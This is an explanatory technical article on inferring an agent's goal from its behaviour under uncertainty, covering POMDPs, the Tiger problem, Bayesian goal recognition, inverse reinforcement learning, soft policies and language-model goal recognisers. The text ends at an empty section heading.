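# Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour when both the goal and the world are uncertain

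## Agents that act on beliefs, and the observers who watch them

Goal inference means working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent and the observer may each be a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Cognitive scientists study the problem as inverse planning, researchers in automated planning call it goal recognition, and machine learning researchers mostly call it inverse reinforcement learning. All three fields share the idea that an observer who knows roughly how an agent with a given goal would behave can use that knowledge to infer the goal from the behaviour.

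Behaviour depends on more than the goal. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of learning human values from behaviour, give the example of someone who takes a drug that most people know to be ineffective. The person may falsely believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may know that it does nothing for the illness and want it for its side effects. That one action fits all three explanations equally well, but they predict different behaviour later. A leaflet about the clinical trials should change the habits of someone with the false belief, but not of someone who wants the side effects.

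Human observers handle cases like this fairly well. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. In one, he leaves his office, walks past a Korean food truck, rounds a building to a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner, although none appears in the scene.

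Baker and colleagues then compared such judgements with computer models of the observer, over 73 scenarios. The model that inferred desires and beliefs together correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simpler model, which assumed that the student knew where every truck was, correlated at 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Leaving out beliefs therefore also made the model worse at matching people's ratings of desires. These figures measure agreement with human judges. They cannot show that the judges were right, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no real desires or beliefs.

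### A decision problem with a hidden state

An agent that acts on beliefs is usually modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the true state directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the framework to artificial intelligence from operations research. *AutoToM* (2025), which infers people's beliefs and goals from descriptions of what they do, still uses it where people see only part of their surroundings.

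In a POMDP, the state, s, is whatever about the world matters to the decision at a given moment. The agent chooses an action, a, after which the state may change and the agent receives an observation, o, which is evidence about the new state but can be misleading. The world model consists of two sets of probabilities: T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(o | s′, a), the chance of then observing o. The reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state. For example, the goal "get lunch" can be expressed as a large reward for eating and a small penalty for each step walked. The relative sizes of these numbers determine how far the agent would walk for a particular lunch. A discount factor, γ, usually makes later rewards count for a little less.

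Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state the world might be in. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability that the action has led to each new state. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that would make the actual observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the others look alike. A robot starts out equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which takes it west one time in ten. Not seeing the goal after the move rules out the third cell, and the robot's belief in the other three shifts from a third each to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

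Once the agent has updated correctly, the belief contains everything in its past that bears on the present state. A policy can therefore be a rule giving the probability of each action at each belief, with no need to consult the whole history. The action value, Q(b, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a at belief b and follows its policy from then on:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′)

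Here V(b′) is the total reward expected from the updated belief onward. An ideal agent takes the action with the highest value. Real agents sometimes make mistakes, so observers commonly model them with a soft policy, which gives every action some probability and gives higher-value actions more.

### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the framework with a small game that researchers still use as a test case. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. It can open a door or listen. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the left or the right, and the growl comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Whenever the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

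At the outset the agent gives each door 0.5. Suppose it listens and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the new probability that the tiger is on the left is

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second growl on the left starts from there:

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

If the second growl had come from the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5, because it depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

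Now for the price of listening. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns on average 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. That comes to −45 with no information, −6.5 after one growl and about +6.7 after two matching ones. An agent with a single move left should open a door only when p exceeds 0.90, since below that even a useless listen, at −1, is the smaller loss. With an unlimited number of moves, Kaelbling and colleagues found, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls. Any pair of growls agrees with probability 0.745, so this takes about 2.7 listens on average, and a round earns roughly 6.7 − 2.7 = 4 before discounting, against −45 for guessing. (In a game played only once, holding out for a lead of three would do better still, at about 5.2. But here every extra growl also delays the next prize.)

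The immediate reward for listening is −1 whichever door hides the tiger. Its value comes entirely from the second term of Q, through the better belief it leads to. The POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information, so asking the way has a value just as walking does. An observer who ignores beliefs will misinterpret listening, because an agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen. If the observer assumes the agent has that knowledge, they have to explain the listening as a mistake or a preference for hearing growls. Steinhardt and Evans describe an everyday version, in which someone travels to a café that has already closed. If we assumed the traveller knew it was closed, they would seem to want a walk.

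### Whose uncertainty, and about what

Suppose an observer who cannot hear the growls watches an agent listen four times and then open the left-hand door. The agent may have listened that many times because the growls disagreed at first, because it thinks its hearing is poor, or because it dreads the tiger more than a penalty of 100 would suggest. Poor hearing can justify a long wait: Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that when growls are only 65 per cent reliable, the best policy is to keep listening until one side leads by five growls. Only the dread of the tiger concerns the agent's goal. It helps to distinguish these explanations, which discussions of "uncertainty" in goal inference often conflate.

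| Who is uncertain | About what | In the Tiger problem | Likely misreading if the observer overlooks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The state | Which door hides the tiger | Listening looks like a pleasure in itself |
| The observer | The agent's goal | How much the agent dreads the tiger, or whether it wants the prize at all | Every oddity looks like an error |
| The observer | What the agent has seen | Which growls it heard | A run of conflicting growls looks like timidity |
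| The observer | The agent's world model | How reliable the agent takes its hearing to be | Distrust of its ears looks like dread of the tiger |
| Nobody: the agent is wrong without knowing it | How the world works | The agent counts on 0.85 when the truth is 0.6 | Bad luck with doors looks like indifference to tigers |

In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner (2011) assume that the observer knows everything about the agent's decision problem except the goal. In the simpler of their two set-ups, the observer also sees everything the agent observes. In the harder one, the observer sees only the agent's actions, and perhaps not all of them. In one example, a man searches three drawers for one of two items, or for both, with a 0.2 chance of overlooking an item that is there. He opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. Going back to drawer 1 would be pointless if he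 always saw what was in it, but because he can miss things, it is a sensible second look and a clue to which item he wants.

Ignorance of the agent's world model is harder to resolve, because seeing everything the agent sees does not remove it. Two agents can hear the same growls and form different beliefs if they differ in how reliable they think their hearing is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the premise that an agent's behaviour may fit several world models. It examines which actions remain possible in a changed environment when the observer cannot tell which of those models the agent has.

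Whether an agent's world model is mistaken is also separate from whether the observer knows what that model is, since an observer can know a wrong model exactly or be uncertain about a correct one. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) addresses mistaken models. People tend to underestimate inertia, for instance, so someone who skids on an icy road may have steered in a way that would have been near-optimal under the physics they assumed.

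The Tiger problem shows how large such an error can get. An agent that trusts its hearing at 0.85 when the true figure is 0.6 will, after a lead of two growls, hold a belief of 0.97 and expect to gain 6.7 by opening the door. The true probability that it has the right side is 0.69, and it loses about 24 on average by opening. *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* (Delecki, Wray and colleagues, 2024) tests planning methods on this mismatch, among others. It also tests how well the same methods serve an observer who wants to identify a goal. The first sentence of the abstract mentions model uncertainty and goal uncertainty together, but they belong to different parties. In the planning tests, the agent has a false model and nobody is watching. In the goal tests, the observer knows the agent's starting belief and sees its observations, and lacks only the goal. A method could do well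 at one and badly at the other, so the two sets of results need to be read separately.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of recovering a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns high reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that, from the start, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wanted both a model of how animals and people learn and a way to obtain reward functions for building capable artificial agents. A reward function also transfers to new settings better than a policy does. A driver's habits on one road may be useless on another, but the wish to arrive quickly and unhurt still applies.

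Russell (1998) first stated the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Choi and Kim (2011) quote the statement in full in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. The observer is given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, "measurements of the sensory inputs to the agent", and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimizing.

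Sensory inputs were thus among the data from the beginning, as they should be for an agent that acts on beliefs. Most algorithms of the next decade did not use them. As Choi and Kim point out, these algorithms assumed that the agent had access to the true state of its environment, though even an expert often has limited senses. Short definitions still tend to omit sensory inputs. For example, *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes IRL as finding the reward function given the transition function and the optimal policy. Russell's own definition includes a model of the environment but does not specify whether the agent has the same model, so it does not cover the driver on the icy road.

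Another assumption, usually unstated, is that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions given its beliefs, is fixed. A POMDP agent updates its beliefs as observations come in, but its policy does not change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even the earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal humans assumes that the human's policy is fixed over time. Someone still learning how to get what they want does not fit that assumption, and their early behaviour may reflect what they have yet to learn more than what they want.

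## How an observer computes the probability of each goal

If the agent's policy is fixed, an observer can work backwards from the agent's behaviour to its goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, worked out how to do this for agents that see the true state. The observer lists the goals the agent might have, works out how an agent with each goal would probably act, and raises the probability of the goals that made the actual behaviour likely.

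To test whether people reason this way, 16 volunteers were shown a dot moving through simple mazes with three possible destinations and asked at various points where they thought it was heading. Their answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a model in which the dot occasionally changed its goal, compared with 0.82 for a model in which the goal never changed. But a crude rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96, because on most trials the latest move and the whole path suggested the same goal. Ramírez and Geffner then extended the calculation to agents that act on beliefs.

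### From action values to goal probabilities

The easiest case is the one where the observer sees everything and lacks only the goal. The observer starts by solving the planning problem once for each candidate goal G, which gives an action value Q_G(b, a) for every action at the beliefs that matter. A soft policy then turns these values into probabilities:

π(a | b, G) = exp(Q_G(b, a) / λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q_G(b, a′) / λ)

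The number λ is the temperature. When it is near 0, the best action gets almost all the probability, and when it is high, all actions become about equally likely. Only differences in value matter. An action worth λ less than another is about 2.7 times less likely. Many papers write β for 1/λ, so a high β means the agent almost always chooses the best action. The choice of temperature can considerably change the probabilities the observer assigns to the goals, as a later section explains.

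Next, the observer follows the agent's track, updating the agent's belief after each observation just as the agent would. The probability of the whole track under goal G is a product with two factors per step, one for the action and one for what the agent then observes:

P(track | G) = π(a₁ | b₀, G) P(o₁ | b₀, a₁) × π(a₂ | b₁, G) P(o₂ | b₁, a₂) × …

Bayes' rule combines this with the prior P(G), the probability the observer gave the goal beforehand:

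P(G | track) = P(track | G) P(G) / Σ_G′ P(track | G′) P(G′)

A Tiger problem with only two moves can be checked by hand. Suppose the observer thinks the agent's reward for opening the tiger's door is either the usual −100 or a milder −20, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The temperature is 5 and there is no discounting. The agent listens, hears a growl on the left, and opens the right-hand door.

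| Event | Probability if the tiger counts −100 | Probability if it counts −20 | Observer's probability for −100 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent listens | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Growl on the left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Agent opens the right-hand door | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The observer learns little from seeing the agent listen, because either agent would probably listen first. The observer learns more from seeing it open the door. After one growl, opening the door has an expected reward of −6.5 for the agent with the usual dread and +5.5 for the relaxed one, while listening again has a reward of −1 for both.

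The growl leaves the observer's estimate where it was, and this is true of observations generally in this easy case. The factor P(o | b, a) depends on the agent's belief and the world model, and neither of them varies with the goal. It therefore appears in the numerator of Bayes' rule and in every term of the denominator, and cancels:

P(G | track) ∝ P(G) × π(a₁ | b₀, G) × π(a₂ | b₁, G) × …

The observer still needs to know what the agent heard, because the growls determine the agent's beliefs, and the actions have to make sense given those beliefs. Opening the right-hand door after a growl on the right would be very strange under either goal.

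### When the world model is in doubt

The cancellation fails if the observer is also unsure of the world model, because the growls are more probable under some models than others. Suppose the agent knows how good its hearing is, but the observer does not know whether growls are 85 or 60 per cent reliable. Two growls agree with probability 0.745 if the hearing is good and 0.52 if it is poor, so a matching pair is evidence of good hearing. This affects what the observer can infer about the goal, since opening a door after two matching growls is sensible for an agent that hears well, but an agent that does so with poor hearing must not mind the tiger much. The observer therefore has to weigh every combination of goal and world model.

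*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) gives the general structure for an agent that sees the state. The unknowns are the reward function, the world model the agent believes in, and the true world model. The probability of each action depends on the first two, and the probability of the resulting change of state depends only on the true model. So if the observer treats the true and believed models as unrelated, the probabilities of the changes of state cancel, and those changes carry no information about the goal. The changes become informative if the observer assumes that the agent's model is roughly correct, because evidence about the true model is then also evidence about the believed one.

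The observer can also learn about the world from the agent's choices. Herman and colleagues note that a competent agent's behaviour carries information even about transitions that nobody has seen. If someone who wants to reach the far bank of a river walks past a bridge, the bridge may be unsafe. The observer can infer this only if it has other reasons to think that the person wants to cross.

### When the observer misses some of the actions

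To handle missing actions, Ramírez and Geffner simulate an agent m times for each candidate goal G. In each run, the agent draws actions from the soft policy, receives random observations from the world model and updates its belief until it reaches the goal. They then count the runs that contain O, the sequence of actions the observer saw, in the right order but possibly with other actions in between. If there are m_O such runs, then P(O | G) ≈ m_O / m. This estimate goes into Bayes' rule as before. Since each run produces its own observations, the observer no longer needs to know what the real agent saw.

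In their example, a man searches three drawers for item A, item B or both. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. Item B is in drawer 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The prior probabilities are 0.4 that he wants A, 0.4 that he wants B and 0.2 that he wants both. The observer saw him go from drawer 1 to drawer 2 and back, and may have missed other actions.

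If he wants A, this is what he should do. He starts with drawer 1, where A is more likely to be. If he doesn't find it, the probability that it is in drawer 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.23, given his 0.2 chance of overlooking it, so drawer 2 is now more likely. If he doesn't find it there either, the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4, and he goes back to drawer 1. If he wants B, he should start with drawer 2. Even if he had looked in drawer 1 and then drawer 2 without success, B would now be in drawer 3 with probability 0.68 and in drawer 1 with probability only 0.05.

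The method gives posteriors of 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both. These are fairly close to the priors, given how well the behaviour suits a search for A, partly because the observations may have gaps. A man looking for B might have opened drawers 2 and 3 several times without the observer noticing, and the method counts simulated runs of that kind as fitting the observations.

The observer can adjust the counting slightly to handle other kinds of partial knowledge. An observer who sees some of the agent's observations can count only the runs that also match those observations. If the observer can't miss certain actions, a run must contain each of them exactly as often as the observer saw it, so not seeing one of these actions is also evidence. An observer who might mistake one action for another can give each run a score between 0 and 1, based on how likely it was to produce the sequence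 they reported.

An observer who does not know the agent's initial belief can list the possible initial beliefs, assign each a probability, and compute the posterior probability of every pair of goal and initial belief. Adding the probabilities of all pairs that share a goal gives the posterior probability of that goal. Ramírez and Geffner only sketched these extensions. In their experiments, the observer did not see some of the agent's actions or any of the agent's observations.

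### How accurate the method is

Besides the drawers, they report results for an office, where the agent wants to print an article, have a coffee or both, and for a kitchen, where a cook collects ingredients for one of several dishes. They generated behaviour for each goal, kept a random 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the actions, and simulated 10,000 runs per goal.

| Problem | States | Accuracy with 30 / 50 / 70% of actions seen | True goal picked, 30 / 50 / 70% | Seconds per sequence |
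|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2,304 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 25 |
| Drawers | 3,072 | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.93 | 39 |
| Kitchen | 69,120 | 0.86 / 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.73 / 0.85 / 0.95 | 95 |

The accuracy figures slightly overstate how well the method performs, because they count every wrong goal it rejects as a success. Random guessing among the three goals in the drawers problem would score 0.56. How often the method picks the true goal is more informative. The agents in these tests also acted on the same action values that the observer used to interpret them. The results therefore show that the method can handle gaps in the evidence, but not how well it works when the observer's model of the agent is wrong.

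Ramírez and Geffner's paper contains two slips. It defines Q as an expected cost but prints the choice rule as exp(βQ), which would make the agent favour the action with the highest expected cost. Reading Q as the negative of the cost corrects this, and *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) prints the rule with a minus sign. Ramírez and Geffner also call a missed true goal a false positive and a wrongly chosen goal a false negative, which reverses normal usage. This second slip seems to affect only the wording. At 30 per cent, precision for the office is 0.97 and the true-positive rate is 1.00, but the two would be equal if precision had been calculated with the labels swapped.

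### The cost of the computation

The planner took between 3 and 10 seconds to solve each problem for all its goals, and simulation took most of the remaining time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had left beliefs out of their own model partly because optimal planning in a POMDP is computationally intractable. The worlds tested here are small, and larger problems need approximate planners, whose errors affect the goal posterior through Q.

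Uncertainty about the agent's initial belief multiplies the number of hypotheses an observer must consider. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) makes the list of beliefs finite by dividing the probability into k equal portions and distributing them over n states in every possible way, which gives C(n + k − 1, k) beliefs. The drawers problem has six possible starting states, so ten portions would give 3,003 beliefs and, with three goals, 9,009 pairs of a goal and a belief. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes an algorithm that saves computation when there are many hypotheses by tracking only a limited sample of them. Each hypothesis in the sample consists of a goal and a partial plan, and the algorithm reweights the sample as new observations arrive.

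Uncertainty about the world model increases the number of possibilities even faster. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) gives the example of an observer who does not know whether lighting a gas burner requires pressing a spark button. K yes-or-no uncertainties like this produce 2^K possible models, which is over a million when K is 20. The paper's method avoids checking every model by using landmarks, which are facts or actions that every successful plan for a goal must include. The observer scores each goal by how many of its landmarks the agent has already reached. This score is fast to compute, but it is a heuristic, not a posterior probability.

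Another option is to train a neural network on examples of behaviour. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated pedestrians heading for one of 24 places. They use Bayesian inverse planning as an approximate upper bound on how well any predictor could do, because the simulated pedestrians take nearly the shortest path, as the inverse planner assumes. Doering and colleagues add that such hand-written assumptions rarely hold outside controlled settings.

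### Observers who choose where to look

In the methods above, the observer uses whatever evidence arrives. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, consider an observer that also has its own tasks. Their example is a robot that has to clean a bathroom and fetch some food while working out which door a person will leave by, so that it can open the right one. Watching the person takes time away from cleaning. They model the robot's own task as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's position and goal, with costs for working, looking and guessing wrong.

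In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) leave out the chores and ask only how the observer should move to identify the goal early. They start with an observer who can place one monitor on a map with two possible destinations, green and purple. The agent is most likely to pass a spot that is on the best route to both, but the observer learns little by watching there because the agent would probably pass it whichever goal it had. A spot on the route to green alone is much more informative, even if the agent never appears there. If an agent heading for green would pass it 80 per cent of the time and one heading for purple 10 per cent, not seeing the agent lowers the probability of green from 0.5 to 0.18.

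Their observer keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position and goal. It plans its own movements by simulating possible futures, with a reward equal to the sum of the squared goal probabilities. The sum is 0.33 when three goals are equally likely and 1 when the observer is certain, so the reward favours moves likely to reveal the agent's goal.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids, with the agent starting at three different distances from the observer. Each of the six combinations of grid size and distance had 50 tasks with three candidate goals. The observer could see a 5-by-5 patch of cells in front of it, unless obstacles blocked its view. The agent planned around hidden costs, so its route could look inefficient from outside. A trial counted as a success if the observer ended up assigning the true goal a probability above 0.5.

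| How the observer moved | What it counted as evidence | Success rate across the six settings |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Sightings only | 12–28% |
| Searched for the agent, then followed it | Sightings only | 16–66% |
| Towards the agent's most likely position | Sightings and failures to see the agent | 60–82% |
| By simulating possible futures | Sightings and failures to see the agent | 30–86% |

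Planning ahead did best when the agent started nearby on the large grid. When the agent started far away on that grid, planning succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for heading towards the agent's most likely position. The researchers suspect the search was too shallow, since on large grids it looked only about four steps ahead and rarely reached a future in which the observer saw the agent. They also compared both ways of counting evidence on identical sequences of observations. Treating a failure to see the agent as evidence gave better results in every setting. The agent in these experiments ignores the observer. Inferring the goal of an agent that wanted to help or mislead the observer would require a different model.

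### Language models as goal recognisers

The methods so far need a world model that is written by hand or learned from data. Language models contain much general knowledge about how people get things done, so they might recognise goals without special preparation. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested four language models on standard planning puzzles: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by lorry, and robots moving containers at a dock.

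Each prompt contained a formal description of the puzzle, the candidate goals (14 or 15 on average) and some of the agent's actions. The model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to one, and then name the highest-scoring goal or goals. An answer counted as correct if it named the true goal. The test used 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with every action visible. For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program that scores goals by landmarks.

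| Accuracy (%) by share of actions seen | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

GPT-OSS-20B led with 10 per cent of the actions visible because it named more goals, averaging 4.9 per problem against 1.3 for the landmark program. Dividing each correct answer by the number of goals named gives GPT-OSS-20B 28 per cent and the landmark program 39 per cent. With all actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B was slightly ahead on this stricter measure, at 94 per cent against 89. The number of goals named also explains why GPT-5.4's score dipped with 30 per cent of the actions visible, when it named only 2.0 goals on average, down from 4.6 with 10 per cent visible.

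Gusmão and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's flat results that it relied on its prior knowledge of the puzzles and failed to take in new evidence. Consistent with this, its explanations often mentioned a telling action that was not reflected in its scores. But the set-up may have made the task harder than necessary. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, and GPT-4o wrote only about 900 tokens per answer. GPT-OSS-20B wrote roughly 7,000 to 11,000, most of them presumably reasoning that came before the scores. Length alone did not help Qwen 3.5-9B, which wrote even more and often returned an empty answer. The models were also not told that actions might be missing from the sequence. Some noticed that a step was impossible without an earlier one and concluded that the whole sequence was invalid, when the observer had just not seen the earlier step.

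Other researchers use a language model for only part of the calculation. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model replaces the planner, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. The model proposes the possible goals, the actions likely under each and their probabilities, which Bayes' rule can then combine by ordinary arithmetic. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar scheme to a robot and a person building something together from different viewpoints, where the robot does not know the person's target. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible target, and a second call to a language model compares the predictions with what the person did. This scheme therefore still relies on a language model to weigh the evidence,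 which GPT-4o did so badly. Weighing the evidence by ordinary arithmetic avoids that problem, but the answer still depends on how good the language model's action probabilities are.

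## What makes a policy more or less committed

A soft policy spreads its probability over several actions, and its entropy measures how widely. At belief b, the entropy is

H(π, b) = −Σₐ π(a | b) log π(a | b)

with natural logarithms. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. One that chooses evenly among four actions has entropy log 4, about 1.39, which is the most that four actions allow. The higher the entropy, the less committed the policy. Entropy in this sense has nothing to do with how sure the agent is of the state: an agent with no idea where the tiger is can still be certain to listen.

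A planner can make a policy less committed by rewarding entropy directly. Delecki and colleagues define the value of a belief as the most the agent can get from reward plus λ times entropy:

U(b) = max over π of [ Σₐ π(a | b) Q(b, a) + λ H(π, b) ]

Here Q(b, a) is the action value as before, but with U(b′) as the value of the next belief. It therefore includes the entropy bonuses the agent expects to receive later.

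### The soft value and the soft policy

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short derivation of the best policy for λ = 1, and it works the same way for any positive λ. The probabilities must add up to one, so the maximisation needs a multiplier, η, for that constraint. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

Q(b, a) − λ log π(a | b) − λ − η = 0.

So log π(a | b) equals Q(b, a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action, and therefore

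π(a | b) = exp(Q(b, a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σₐ′ exp(Q(b, a′)/λ).

This is the softmax rule that observers commonly assume. To find the value, rewrite the rule as −λ log π(a | b) = λ log Z − Q(b, a) and average both sides over the policy's actions. The left-hand side becomes λH, and adding the average Q to both sides leaves

U(b) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(b, a)/λ).

Researchers call this function the log-sum-exp. Substituting it for U in the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation, which is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by a log-sum-exp.

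The Tiger agent from earlier has one move left and has heard one growl on the left. At λ = 5 it opens the right-hand door a quarter of the time and otherwise listens. Its average reward is −2.4, and its entropy of 0.56 adds a bonus of 2.8, so its soft value is 0.4. Always listening, the action with the highest expected reward, would give it only −1.

The soft value is at least the highest Q and exceeds it by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As λ approaches 0, the gap closes and the policy becomes hard, except when actions tie. At very large λ, the bonus outweighs the rewards and the choice becomes random. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) proves that when an agent sees the state, the reward it earns, excluding the bonus, never rises with λ. A softer policy can therefore reduce the reward an agent earns but not increase it, as long as the agent's world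 model is right.

Behaviour can reveal λ only relative to the scale of the rewards, as Pitis also points out, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that the penalty for the tiger is 100.

### Softness during planning and softness afterwards

An observer can compute a soft policy in two ways. The first is to plan for an agent that always takes the best action, then apply the softmax rule to the resulting values. The second is to use the log-sum-exp at every step of planning, so that the value of an action also depends on the agent's freedom at later steps.

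Planning with hard values and softening them afterwards can give a very different policy from soft planning. Suppose an agent comes to a junction where left leads to a single route worth 10, and right leads to a second junction with four routes worth 10 each. Under hard planning, left and right are both worth 10, so softening the values afterwards gives each a probability of 1/2. Under soft planning, left is worth 10 but right is worth λ log(4 exp(10/λ)) = 10 + λ log 4. The agent then goes right with probability 4/5, whatever the temperature λ, and takes each of the five routes with probability 1/5.

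*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) draws this contrast using three equally good routes. Softening hard values gave the routes probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, while the paper's own model gave each a third. In a deterministic world without discounting, soft planning makes the probability of a whole route proportional to exp(total reward/λ), so where the routes branch does not affect their probabilities.

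Softening hard values can mislead an observer considerably about which routes are likely. If the values of the four right-hand routes are raised to 11 each and λ is set to 5, the left-hand route becomes the worst of the five. Softened hard values still make it the most likely, at 0.45 against 0.14 for each of the others, whereas soft planning gives it 0.17 and the others 0.21 each. An observer who relied on the softened hard values would be too surprised when an agent took one of the best routes, because other routes were just as good.

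The rule is no longer exact when rewards are discounted or actions have random results. With a discount factor of 0.9 between the two junctions, the odds of going right in the original example fall from 4:1 to about 3.5:1. When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues' rule for whole paths is only an approximation, and the soft Bellman equation is safer to use.

### The trouble with duplicates

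Suppose the four right-hand routes are four lanes of the same road. Dividing the road into lanes should not change where people want to go, but it raises the soft planner's predicted probability of going right from 1/2 to 4/5. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which a model predicts that a traveller is more likely to take the bus once half the buses are painted blue.

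Computing hard values first and applying a softmax afterwards avoids the problem with duplicates only when they appear at a later decision. If the duplicates are all options in the same decision, any softmax rule has the problem. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Together, the paraphrases get 91 per cent of the probability.

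Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this on people. They asked online volunteers to choose a path round an obstacle in the middle of a small grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A separate group of 37 people saw two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The softmax rule predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, but 41 per cent did. Bobu and colleagues' own rule, which divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths, predicted 47.5 per cent. The result is evidence against the plain softmax rule, but the group was too small to show that the adjusted rule is exactly right.

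The same crowding distorts inference. If a demonstrated path has many near-copies, the softmax rule gives it a low probability under every reward function that favours such paths, so the observer learns too little from it, and too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that inference with each rule was more accurate when the simulated people had followed that same rule, so an observer gains from the adjustment only if people lump similar paths together.

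Other remedies change the model in different places:

- Nested logit, an economists' model that Pitis recommends, has the agent choose a group of similar actions and then an action within it. In the junction example the odds of going right become 4 to the power k, where k runs from 1 (four separate routes) down towards 0 (one road).
- Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, reward the entropy of the next state in place of the entropy of the action. Two buttons that do the same thing then earn no extra bonus.
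- Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, correct the reward. Their example is a program that builds molecules from fragments and makes one molecule too often because it can add the fragments in two orders. Charging each order λ log 2 halves its weight and removes the bias.
- Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, add a parameter for how much the agent dislikes large menus. The standard soft planner, which always welcomes another option, is a special case.

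All but the last need someone to decide which actions count as the same, and that depends on the problem. If the four routes are separate streets, each with its own traffic, there is a better chance that at least one is clear today, and 4/5 may be a sensible prediction.

### Soft planning over beliefs

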